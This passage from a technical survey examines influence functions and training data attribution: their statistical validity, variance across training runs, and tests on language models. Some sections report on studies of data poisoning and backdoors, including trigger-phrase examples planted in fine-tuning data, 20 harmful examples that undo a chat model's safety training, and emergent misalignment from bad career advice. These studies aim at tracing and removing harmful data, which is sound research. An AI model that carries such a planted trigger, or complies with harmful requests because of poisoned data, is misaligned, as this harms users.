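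Nilsen and colleagues' results do not show what happens in networks that memorise their training data, because their networks classified only 97.9% of the training digits and 70.1% of the training photographs correctly. One possible remedy is to estimate G from gradients on held-out examples, which do not shrink just because the model has memorised its training set. This would barely change the answer for the two-mean model, and it would not make the first-order expansion valid for a network with as many parameters as examples.

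### The discriminative jackknife

Another remedy is to replace the training residuals with leave-one-out errors, which remain large when a model memorises its training data. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) uses these errors to construct intervals for the labels of new inputs.

1. For each training example i, estimate the parameters that training would have reached without it.
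2. Record the error rᵢ that this altered model makes on example i.
3. Use the altered model to predict the label of x, then subtract rᵢ from the prediction and add rᵢ to it.
4. Take a low quantile of all the lower values and a high quantile of all the upper values as the ends of the interval.

The errors account for noise in the labels, and the differences between the altered models' predictions account for uncertainty about the fit at x. The interval is for a new label, whereas the sandwich estimator gives the variance of a fitted parameter or prediction.

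Earlier work by Barber and colleagues on the jackknife+ guarantees that, with exact retraining, an interval aimed at 90% coverage contains the new label at least 80% of the time, however wrong the model is. Alaa and van der Schaar avoid retraining by expressing the retrained parameters as a series. The first term is the ordinary influence score, and later terms use higher derivatives. Their guarantee assumes infinitely many terms, but they generally use two. In one simulation, the first term alone gave intervals of the same width everywhere, while adding the second made them wider where training data were scarce.

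The experiments used networks with 100 hidden units on four small regression datasets, with a target coverage of 90%. The intervals contained between 93.8% and 99.8% of the test labels. The higher figure suggests that some intervals were wider than necessary. Deep ensembles, which train several networks and use the spread of their predictions, covered less than 24% on every dataset. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the spread alone leaves out noise in the labels.

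The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it can hide misspecification in one part of the data. In the two-group example, the method pools the errors from both groups, so a 90% interval would extend about 3.85 units either way. It would cover nearly every new point in the first group but only about 80% in the second.

Influence approximations also bring back the problem of perfect fits. If the gradient on a training example is zero, the first two terms of the series are zero, so the altered model is identical to the original and its error on the example is zero too. Only real retraining, or a better approximation to it, would reveal the leave-one-out error.

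In *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020) delete blocks of related observations to account for dependence over time. Deleting a patient's whole record is analogous to clustering text by document. They predicted the next day's white blood cell count from 5,833 sequences of hospital measurements, each lasting up to ten days. With a target of 90%, their intervals covered 94.4% of the outcomes, compared with 83.6% for a network trained to predict quantiles and 49.2% for a dropout-based method. But their intervals were wider, averaging 13.2 units compared with 8.3 for the quantile network and 4.0 for the dropout method.

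### Language models and Laplace methods for adapters

None of these studies tested sandwich or infinitesimal-jackknife variances on a large language model, so their results are not direct evidence of how well the estimators work there. Research on the uncertainty of fine-tuned language models has often taken a Bayesian approach instead. It usually concerns adapters, the thin matrices that LoRA trains.

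*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) describes Laplace-LoRA, a method by Yang and colleagues (2024). Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes the adapters with a penalty on large weights, then treats the result as the centre of a normal distribution over their parameters. The covariance comes from the inverse Hessian, which the method approximates with Kronecker factors and then compresses further. A sandwich estimator would also include a separate gradient covariance between two copies of the inverse Hessian.

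If the model is correct and there is plenty of data, the Laplace covariance and the sandwich agree. Under misspecification they can differ, because the Laplace covariance describes how uncertain someone who trusted the model should be after seeing the data, while the sandwich describes how the fit would vary between datasets. In the two-group example, with a negligible penalty, the Laplace variance for the sum of the means is 0.02 whether the second group's true variance is 1, 9 or 100. It also would not reflect the elevenfold increase caused by dependence within documents.

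The Laplace method also depends on the prior, the assumption made before fine-tuning about how large the adapter's changes are likely to be. The prior matters most in directions where the data contribute little curvature. If they contribute a total curvature of 1, a prior precision (the inverse of the prior variance) of 1 gives a posterior variance of 0.5, while a prior precision of 10 gives 0.09. If they contribute 1,000, the posterior variance is about 0.001 with either prior.

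Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate the prior's scale before fine-tuning, using the pretrained model's errors and gradients on the fine-tuning data. Under their approximation, the best prior precision is inversely proportional to the square root of the adapter's rank, so it halves when the rank rises from 4 to 16. They report better predictions and calibration on RoBERTa-large, an older language model, than when they chose the prior by its marginal likelihood. A better prior makes the Bayesian calculation more sensible, but the calculation still omits G.

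Samplawski and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with deep ensembles, dropout and methods that learn a distribution over the adapter's parameters during fine-tuning, but did not include a sandwich or jackknife estimator. They measured accuracy and how well the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes on multiple-choice questions, not how much the fine-tuned model would vary with new training data. A sandwich estimator could be unreliable in their set-up. They trained the 7-billion-parameter models for 5,000 steps with four examples per step, so a run on the smallest dataset, with 640 questions, used each question about 31 times. If the adapter memorised the answers, the training gradients would make G too small.

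Adapters are small enough to test these estimators directly. A researcher could fine-tune 100 adapters from the same starting weights, each on a bootstrap sample of the same documents, and measure the variance of a query across the resulting models. With 100 runs, chance would typically move the measured variance by about 14%, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.02 from 0.10. The researcher could then compare the measured variance with the Laplace variance and with sandwich estimates computed by token and by document, to see which came closest and whether held-out gradients improved the result.

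## How much influence scores vary between training runs

Retraining the same network with a new random seed changes its predictions and may also change its influence scores. These two kinds of variation are separate. Sandwich estimators use influence scores to estimate how much a query varies, and treat each score as a known number. But the scores also vary with the sample of training data, the seed and the approximations in the calculation.

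### Where the variation comes from

The example with two groups of 100 points, where the second group's variance is 9 instead of the assumed 1, shows how much scores depend on the sample. If the query is the second group's fitted mean, the score of a fixed point in that group is twice its signed distance from the fitted mean. The fitted mean has a variance of 0.09 across samples, so the score has a variance of 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A point 6 units above the true mean scores close to 12 in almost every sample. A point only 0.3 above it scores about 0.6 on average, and its score is negative in about one sample in six.

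A sandwich-type estimate can capture this variation by treating the score itself as the query. Extra weight on another second-group point with residual r changes the fitted mean at a rate of 2r and therefore the score at a rate of −4r. The squares of these rates sum to 14,400 over the group, and dividing by 200² gives the correct variance, 0.36. The inverse Hessian, which relies on the assumed noise, would give 0.04. In a neural network, the calculation must also include each example's effect on the Hessian, which requires third derivatives of the loss.

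The seed determines the starting weights and usually the order of the data. Suppose the model still predicts θ for one kind of input and θ² for another, equally common kind, but the real averages are now 0 and 4. The loss has two equally good minima, at θ = 1.87 and θ = −1.87, and the starting value determines which one training reaches. If the query is θ, a training example of the first kind with value 1 has a score of (1 − θ)/7, since the Hessian is 7 at both minima. The score is therefore −0.12 in runs that end at the positive minimum and +0.41 in the others, even though the training data are the same.

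A sandwich estimate cannot capture the variation between seeds because it covers only small movements around the minimum that training found. With 200 examples, it gives θ a standard deviation of about 0.03 at either minimum, while the standard deviation across seeds is 1.87. Retraining on the same data with new seeds measures the seed's effect alone, while retraining on bootstrap samples with a new seed each time measures the combined effect of seed and sample.

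Some approximations are random too. LiSSA samples examples, and TRAK projects gradients onto random directions. Repeating the calculation reveals this noise, and averaging the repeats reduces it. The damping and the choice of curvature matrix stay the same in every repeat, so the errors they cause do not show up as variation. For example, the empirical Fisher gave a second-group point with residual 3 a score of 0.67 instead of 6. Across new samples, that score would mostly stay between 0.4 and 0.9, so an interval based on its variation would be narrow and exclude the correct score.

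### Attribution for a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, because the starting weights and the choice of batches vary between runs. They aim to predict how removing a training example changes the distribution of the model's outputs on a query. They measure the change by the difference in means, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

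These measures can disagree. Suppose half the runs of the model with two minima end at each minimum. An example of the first kind with value 0 then has a score of −0.27 at the positive minimum and +0.27 at the negative one, so its average score is zero. Deleting it leaves the average output unchanged but moves both minima outwards by about 0.27/200 = 0.0013, which raises the variance.

To estimate such changes without retraining on the reduced dataset, a researcher trains several models on the full data, computes the example's score I in each, and subtracts I/N from each model's output f. Comparing the shifted outputs with the originals gives any of the three measures. To first order, the change in variance is

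−(2/N) Cov(f, I)

where the covariance is taken across training runs. An example that has the same score in every run shifts all the outputs equally, so it cannot change their variance.

In a regression task with one input, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another made the predictions much more uncertain but changed their average only modestly. They also trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, then estimated what the networks would output if retrained on a subset of the data. These estimates were closer to the retrained networks' actual outputs than the original networks' outputs were, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the reduction. These networks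 are small, so the results don't establish the same accuracy for large language models.

The distributional view may also explain why influence scores often fail to predict leave-one-out effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the test may be too noisy. Suppose a model's output on a query has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, and deleting one example shifts the mean output by 0.001. Measuring that shift with a standard error of half its size would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Deleting 100 similar examples together would shift the mean by 0.1, and eight runs of each kind would be enough. If seeds move the output ten times as much as typical deletions do, even perfect scores would correlate at only about 0.1 with the results of single retraining runs. MAGIC avoids this noise by fixing the seed and the data order.

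### Influence functions as a limit of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions also arise from unrolling, which differentiates through the training run. They track the response r, the rate at which the parameters change as an example loses weight, and update it at each training step:

r ← (I − ηH_b) r + ηg

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H_b is the Hessian of the current batch's loss. If the batch contains the example, the vector g is the example's gradient, suitably scaled; otherwise g is zero. This calculation runs alongside training and does not require saved parameters from earlier steps, but it requires a separate r for every example.

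They prove that r approaches the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient, which is the parameter shift that the influence formula gives for removing weight from that example. The proof does not require a convex loss or a unique minimum, but it does assume the following.

1. The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and do not change too abruptly as the parameters move.
2. The learning rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, as they do if it is 1/t at step t.
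3. The parameters and the response remain bounded, and training approaches local minima. At a saddle point, the response would diverge.
4. At these minima, the example's gradient has no component in flat directions, and the curvature in every other direction stays above some positive value.
5. From any nearby starting point, gradient descent in very small steps reaches a minimum quickly enough.

None of these assumptions concerns where the data came from, so the model can be misspecified. But the limit contains the Hessian, so the theorem does not justify replacing the Hessian with the empirical Fisher.

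In the limit, the inverse is a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions of zero curvature. In those directions, the response can have another component that depends on the history of the run. Runs with different seeds could therefore give different results for a query that is sensitive to a flat direction. In generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, this component is zero throughout training. In the concrete network, the query's gradient had only a tiny component in flat directions, and late in training the two methods' predicted effects had a correlation of about 0.9. The methods agreed better at smaller learning rates. A language model whose training stops after a fixed number of steps may be far from this limit.

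Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions from a Boltzmann distribution, which makes parameter settings with lower loss more probable. Suppose the weight of a training example changes slightly. As the randomness in the distribution shrinks, shifting each model by its influence estimate gives the best match, to leading order, to the new distribution. This theorem assumes that the example has the same loss at every global minimum. A correct model guarantees this when data is unlimited, because every global minimum then reproduces the true distribution.

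A misspecified model can violate the assumption. In the model with two minima, the example with value 1 has a loss of 0.38 at the positive minimum and 4.12 at the negative one. Giving this example slightly more weight makes the total loss lower at the positive minimum than at the negative one, and as the randomness shrinks, the whole distribution moves to the positive minimum. The influence scores predict only a small movement around each minimum.

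### Different questions give different rankings

Scores can also disagree when every training run reaches the same minimum, because they may answer different questions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (a different group from the one behind LoRIF), define an influence by three choices:

- the behaviour, such as the loss on a query or the logit of its correct answer;
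- the intervention, such as deleting an example or increasing its weight;
- the training process that follows, such as one gradient step or training to a new minimum.

They tested these choices on a penalised logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, for images of clothing, and on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The table compares rankings by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of training examples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

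| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and correct-answer logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
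| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

In the logistic regression, replacing the loss with the correct answer's logit leaves about 70% of pairs in the same order. Replacing the inverse-Hessian response with a single gradient step leaves about 52%, barely more than chance. Both differences can occur without misspecification. The hard margin is the correct answer's logit minus the largest other logit. A smooth version of this margin gave exactly the same ranking as the loss, because for a single query it always rises when the loss falls. The rankings may differ when scores are summed over many queries.

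The near-zero values for deletion in the convolutional network are harder to interpret. After the researchers aligned the signs of the two interventions, only 5% of examples had effects with the same sign when the extra weight was 0.001, and 11% when it was 0.1. This is probably because training had not finished, so further optimisation moved the query in the same direction whether an example lost or gained weight. Noise in that extra training could then have hidden the effect of any single example.

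Changing the behaviour also affects how well the scores find wrong labels. Li and colleagues tested this on a larger image classifier trained with 20% of its labels wrong, and found that no behaviour was best for every method. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.2 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Using the correct-answer logit instead of the loss raised this area from 0.349 to 0.602 with TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients over several saved models, but lowered it from 0.535 to 0.421 with LiSSA.

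In another test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. They then used TracIn to look for these 500 examples. Scores based on the loss over the whole response reached 0.481 ± 0.223 over three training seeds, while scores based on the answer's logit reached 0.872 ± 0.028. The logit-based scores therefore found more of the harmful examples and did so more consistently across runs. But the margins show only how much the quality of the whole ranking varies, and that quality can stay stable even when individual scores change a lot.

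### Averaging over trained models

The usual response to seed noise is to train several models and average their scores. Averaging over M independent runs divides the variance due to the seed by M. In the model with two minima, the example with value 1 has an average score of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs, so it takes about 14 runs for the average to be two standard errors from zero.

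Averaging scores across runs does not remove the effect of the sample, which is the same in every run, or any error that all the runs share. The average also describes the runs together rather than any one model. A developer whose deployed model is at the positive minimum needs that model's score, −0.12, which has the opposite sign to the average.

### Covariances across perturbed models

In *DAUNCE*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid computing curvature by training many slightly different copies of one model. For each copy, they draw a random subset of the training data and add a random multiple of each example's original gradient to the training objective. A training example's score for a query is the covariance, across copies, between the example's loss and the query's loss.

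Leaving out the subsampling, the random terms move the parameters by approximately

H⁻¹ (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ₀)

where θ₀ is now the original model's parameters, and each σᵢ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The covariance of these movements is proportional to H⁻¹GH⁻¹, where H and G come from the training data. In their proof, Pan and colleagues replace G with H, which leaves H⁻¹, the matrix in the influence formula. This step relies on the information equality, so it generally fails in a misspecified model. (They also take the variance of σᵢ to be 1 when it is 1/3, but this constant does not affect the ranking.)

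In the two-group example, H⁻¹ is diag(2, 2), but H⁻¹GH⁻¹ is diag(2, 18). For the sum of the two means, a first-group point with residual 2 scores 4 with either matrix. A second-group point with residual 1 should score 2, but the covariance method gives it 18, up to a common scale factor. The covariance method therefore exaggerates the noisy group's influence, which the empirical Fisher understated, and ranks the two points in the wrong order. Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian scores are also covariances, but they do not require G to equal H, because the random noise in their sampler does not come from the training gradients.

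One could avoid the problem by recording each σᵢ and computing its covariance with the query, which gives the influence score up to a constant even if G and H differ. But the query depends on all N random numbers, so its correlation with any one of them is typically about 1/√N. With 20,000 training examples, detecting a typical score would take tens of thousands of copies. Another option is to compute the gradients in the random terms on labels drawn from the model. The middle matrix would then be the Fisher information, which is often closer to H.

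In tests with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues used 200 copies and obtained an LDS similar to EK-FAC's and higher than those of TRAK and LoGra. TRAK was at a disadvantage because they ran it on a single model instead of averaging over several, as is usual. They found that their method's LDS with K copies followed the curve 0.16 × (1 − e^(−0.085K)), which reaches 90% of its maximum at 27 copies and never exceeds 0.16. Most of the remaining error must come from something else, such as the approximations in the scores or seed noise in the retrained models.

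For language models, Pan and colleagues trained 100 perturbed adapters for 30 steps each. On a mathematics task with Qwen2.5-7B, removing the examples ranked highest by their method lowered performance more than removing those ranked highest by LoGra. On an instruction-following task with Llama-3.1-8B, LoGra did slightly better when they removed 5,000 of the 20,000 examples, but worse when they removed more.

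They also fine-tuned several OpenAI models through the public interface, without access to gradients, and included 500 examples with a hidden trigger word. For queries containing that word, the highest-ranked examples consistently included some of those 500. This test needed only 50 perturbed models, but finding examples with an unusual trigger word is much easier than estimating the size of an influence.

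### An interval for the LDS

A researcher can calculate a bootstrap interval for an average LDS by resampling the queries with replacement and recomputing the average each time. If the LDS has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 1,000 independent queries, the average has a standard error of about 0.01. The large number of queries makes the interval narrow, even though the scores may be useless for some of them.

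Resampling only the queries leaves out the uncertainty from the retrained models, which all queries share. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.291 ± 0.0065 for one set of artworks, using models trained on 64 random halves of the data. With 64 models, a rank correlation for a single query has a standard error of about 0.13 when there is no real relationship. Resampling the models as well as the queries would include this error. Including the variation in the scores themselves would also require recomputing them from new training runs.

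None of this gives an interval for an individual score. The LDS adds up the scores of thousands of examples, so one wrong score hardly changes it. If 10,000 examples have scores of similar size and the sign of one is reversed, the new predicted sums still have a correlation of about 0.9998 with the original ones.

### Intervals and tests for individual scores

Some Bayesian work treats each attribution score as a random variable. A 2023 paper by Nguyen and colleagues does this to represent randomness in training. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) cite that paper in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, but they measure how much the uncertainty about a prediction would increase without certain training examples. They approximate the network with a Gaussian process, which gives a normal distribution for each prediction, and calculate the increase in entropy.

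Such an entropy score measures uncertainty about the prediction, so it does not provide an interval for an influence score. It also depends on the assumed noise. If the two groups share one true mean and the model assumes equal variances, removing any of the 200 points increases the entropy by ½ log(200/199), or about 0.0025 nats. Every point therefore gets the same score, although a point in the clean group is nine times as informative as one in the noisy group.

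Repeated training runs are enough to compute a simple interval for an example's influence score. Suppose a researcher computes the score in 10 runs with different seeds, and the scores are roughly normal with a sample standard deviation of s. The 95% interval for the average score extends about 0.7s either way, while the interval for the score in the next run extends about 2.4s. The first interval is relevant to someone choosing data for future training, and the second to someone who wants to know whether a finding will hold in another run. If the 10 runs use the same data, neither interval includes variation from which documents were sampled. Retraining on bootstrap samples of whole documents would include that variation. The researcher can still score a document in runs that leave it out, because the formula needs only the document's gradient.

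Testing many scores produces false positives. If none of 20,000 training examples had any influence on average, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 1,000 of them. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would require a score about 4.7 standard errors from zero, even with many runs. The highest scores are also likely to be overestimates, because examples with positive errors are more likely to rank near the top. If all the true scores were zero and the errors were independent and normal, the largest of 20,000 estimates would typically be about four standard errors above zero. A researcher can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to choose the examples and a separate set to estimate their scores.

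## Tests of influence scores on language models

Researchers cannot check many influence scores individually on a large language model, so they test whole rankings. Some retrain the model without the highest-scoring data. Others check whether people already consider the highest-scoring texts relevant. A third approach is to choose training data using the scores and see whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. Published results conflict, partly because a ranking can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

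### What each test can show

Retraining without the data is the only test that measures the data's effect on the model. The result needs to be compared with that of retraining without a random group of the same size, because removing any data can do some harm. Retraining measures the combined effect of a group, which may differ greatly from the sum of the individual effects. If a thousand pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the correct score for each page is close to zero because deleting one changes almost nothing, but deleting all thousand may remove the fact from the model.

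Retrieval tests take much less compute because they require no retraining, but a person has to decide in advance which texts are relevant. A text that states a fact may not affect the model's answer, and texts that don't state it may. A keyword search can do well on retrieval tests without giving any information about what caused the answer, because it returns the same texts whether or not the model trained on them.

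Steering tests show whether scores are useful, but any measure that tracks the behaviour can succeed, including a classifier that uses only the training texts. Success is evidence that a score measures causal influence only if the score beats such alternatives and the researcher changes the data as its formula describes, by changing how much each example counts.

### A search for harmful examples

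In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached an especially pessimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned adapters for two open chat models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In one test, the training data contained 20 harmful requests with compliant answers and 230 harmless instructions. Llama then complied with about 90% of other harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone, so the 20 examples were almost certainly responsible.

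The researchers scored the training examples for harmful queries and checked whether the highest-scoring one was among the 20. On Llama, a plain comparison of gradients succeeded in 0.1% of cases, LiSSA in 0.3% and DataInf in 7.3%, all below the 8% expected from random choice. RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations instead of gradients, succeeded in 97.7%.

The results were far enough below chance to suggest that a few harmless examples with large gradients ranked first for almost every query. For a question about insider trading, both LiSSA and the plain comparison ranked an explanation of linear regression first. The formulas Li and colleagues used omit Barshan and colleagues' correction for such outliers.

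Although the scores would not have helped someone find the harmful data, they may still have correctly estimated the effect of removing a single example. If 19 harmful examples are enough to undo the model's safety training, removing a twentieth has little effect. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model with single examples left out, so they could not distinguish a wrong score from a correct score for a redundant example.

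RepSim's success was also narrower than its top-ranked examples suggest. Only about half of its 20 highest-ranked examples were harmful on Llama, and 16% were harmful on Mistral, where random selection would give 8%.

In another test, the training examples belonged to known classes: five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence, or ten kinds of arithmetic problem. The table gives the percentage of test examples whose top-ranked training example came from the same class.

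| Task | Model | Plain gradients | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Llama 2 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Emotions | Mistral | 43.8 | 43.7 | 35.5 | 92.2 |
| Sentence transformations | Llama 2 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Sentence transformations | Mistral | 54.0 | 54.1 | 32.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 2 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | Mistral | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 100 |

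Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the top-ranked examples. For emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by RepSim produced more accurate models than those chosen by influence scores. This result is useful for selecting data, but the best examples for training a new model need not be the ones that most affected an existing model.

### Three explanations for the poor results

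Li and colleagues blame approximation error first. They argue that when most directions have no curvature, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, so the scores reduce to a plain comparison of gradients. This follows only if the remaining curvatures are small compared with λ. With λ = 0.01, I/λ would overstate the inverse about a hundredfold in a direction of curvature 1. The directions with no curvature matter little here, because a direction that leaves every training prediction unchanged contributes nothing to any training gradient.

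The explanation fits the experiments, where LiSSA's results were nearly the same as those of plain gradients. Heavy damping or too few iterations may have removed almost all the effect of curvature. If so, misspecification probably did not cause LiSSA's failures, because the choice of curvature matrix would have had little effect on the scores. Misspecification could have affected DataInf, which builds its matrix from gradients on the actual labels. But on emotions and sentence transformations, DataInf did better than plain gradients with Llama and worse with Mistral, so there is no consistent pattern to attribute to its matrix.

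Unfinished training is a plausible explanation for the influence methods' poor accuracy. Li and colleagues computed scores at many points during fine-tuning and found that the accuracy of these methods was poor and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high. Unfinished training would cause the same problem in a correctly specified model.

Li and colleagues argue that influence scores measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. This is the third of their explanations and the one they consider most fundamental. Fine-tuning Llama moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful, but its compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 points with the harmful data.

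An influence score for a query multiplies the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects on the score. The objection to using distance as a measure of influence is a good one, but it does not apply here because the score does not use distance. A mismatch between the query and the behaviour is a more serious concern. The query was the loss on one particular answer, and a training example can make that wording less likely while making the model more likely to comply.

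### Facts and keyword search

Tests on factual knowledge usually treat texts that state the fact as the right answer, and influence scores do poorly by that standard. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) describes two earlier results. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving texts that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55% of cases.

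Sindlinger and colleagues wanted a standard of relevance that had some causal support. Their procedure was as follows.

1. Remove from the corpus the sentences with some property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both entities in a fact.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model answers correctly and the other model does not.
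4. Score the training sentences for those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

One study used GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and scored a sample of about five million training sentences. Each test question paired a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The study ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence scores for the two test sentences, which cancels much of the influence on features that the test sentences share.

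Removing a grammatical construction from the training data usually had a clear effect. In the largest model, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context, fell from 86% to 54%. Removing facts had much less effect. The model trained on Wikipedia was right on 20.5% of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its corpus, and filtering lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Only 261 of those facts passed the third step.

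In the largest grammar model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right construction in tests of "there" with words such as "few" or "all". The highest figure was 51% for both negative-context words and word order in questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the highest figure was 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, since a search for "himself" finds sentences containing "himself". It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else, including facts. The result on facts does not contradict Chang and colleagues. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves only a search for "France". BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement only.

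For the Wikipedia facts, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned just one. The test counts sentences that mention just one entity as misses, but the filtering had removed those sentences too for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions. Some of the "misses" may therefore have helped the full model learn the fact.

Other misses look like side effects of the scoring. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, and many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length to limit outliers, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. This would also happen with a correctly specified model.

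Misspecification could still contribute to the difference between TrackStar and K-FAC, because TrackStar's matrix resembles the empirical Fisher. But TrackStar gave the best results on facts and K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, so neither matrix was better on every test. The experiment also used only one random seed, so it is not enough to attribute either advantage to misspecification.

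### Removing the indirect evidence

Researchers can test the sentences that look like misses by removing them and retraining. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five language models with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each from a different starting point. Their query was a smooth measure of how strongly a model preferred the grammatical sentence in each of several hundred pairs. They scored the training data with EK-FAC and used Barshan and colleagues' correction for outliers.

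For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside sentences that contained the construction itself, as far as hand-written rules could find them. They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting point with the data in the same order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

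Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy on new pairs more than the control did for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the high-scoring ones. For five common phenomena, removing 60,000 random sentences that contained the construction also lowered it less.

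The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the high-scoring sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points from the original model, while removing those chosen for a different phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3. If the high-scoring sentences were just useful for learning English in general, the two figures would have been similar.

For 14 of the 15 phenomena, less than 19% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences contained the construction. A retrieval test would count the rest as errors, even though removing a large group of them did more harm than removing keyword matches. The low retrieval figures for reflexives and facts in the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that the scores were wrong about causal effect.

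Dai and colleagues did not test individual scores or predict the size of the drop. The largest drops also tended to occur where the models had learned least. On one type of question, the original models chose the grammatical sentence only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In such cases, removing data may change a superficial preference rather than grammatical knowledge.

A model of this size is almost certainly misspecified for Wikipedia text, so misspecification does not prevent EK-FAC from finding influential groups of sentences. The scores might have worked better under a correct model, but this experiment did not include one for comparison.

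### A cheaper substitute for retraining

Chang and colleagues proposed the tail-patch test, which replaces retraining with a single extra training step on the top-ranked texts and measures how much this step changes the probability of the query. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used an absolute version that counts increases and decreases alike. They tested a GPT-2-type model trained on 230 million tokens from Wikipedia.

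In a test with 25 queries and ten texts per query, the texts TrackStar chose changed the probability by 8.9% on average, barely more than the 8.8% for random texts. Texts chosen by BM25 changed it by 57.0%, and those chosen by the researchers' own method changed it by 77.7%. Their method briefly trains one copy of the model towards the query and another away from it, then ranks training texts by the difference in their loss between the two models.

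The tail patch favours methods that ignore curvature. For plain gradient descent, a small step on a text changes the query in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, which is the influence formula without H⁻¹. An exact influence score could therefore lose to a plain gradient comparison, since the two rankings can be almost unrelated, as they were in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*

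Berdoz and colleagues also took a second model, trained on books, and retrained it without the selected texts. Removing the texts their method selected raised the loss more than removing those selected by BM25 or TrackStar. This is better evidence, but the test covered only four generated passages, and Berdoz and colleagues were testing their own method. They also left out the part of TrackStar's matrix that depends on the queries, as Chang and colleagues had done for open-ended text.

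### Emergent misalignment and the choice of query

After filtering the career-advice examples from both ends of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues tested the scores between the extremes by training separate models on successive tenths of the ranking. The rate of misaligned answers generally rose with the scores. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the model trained on the top tenth and about 20 points lower for the one trained on the bottom tenth.

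Another test distinguished finding bad training data from finding the data that causes bad behavior. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice, then tried to identify the bad half. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, did so almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC scores changed the rate of misaligned answers at least as much as filtering by WildGuard scores. Some bad advice does more damage than the rest, and a classifier that only separates bad from good can miss this difference.

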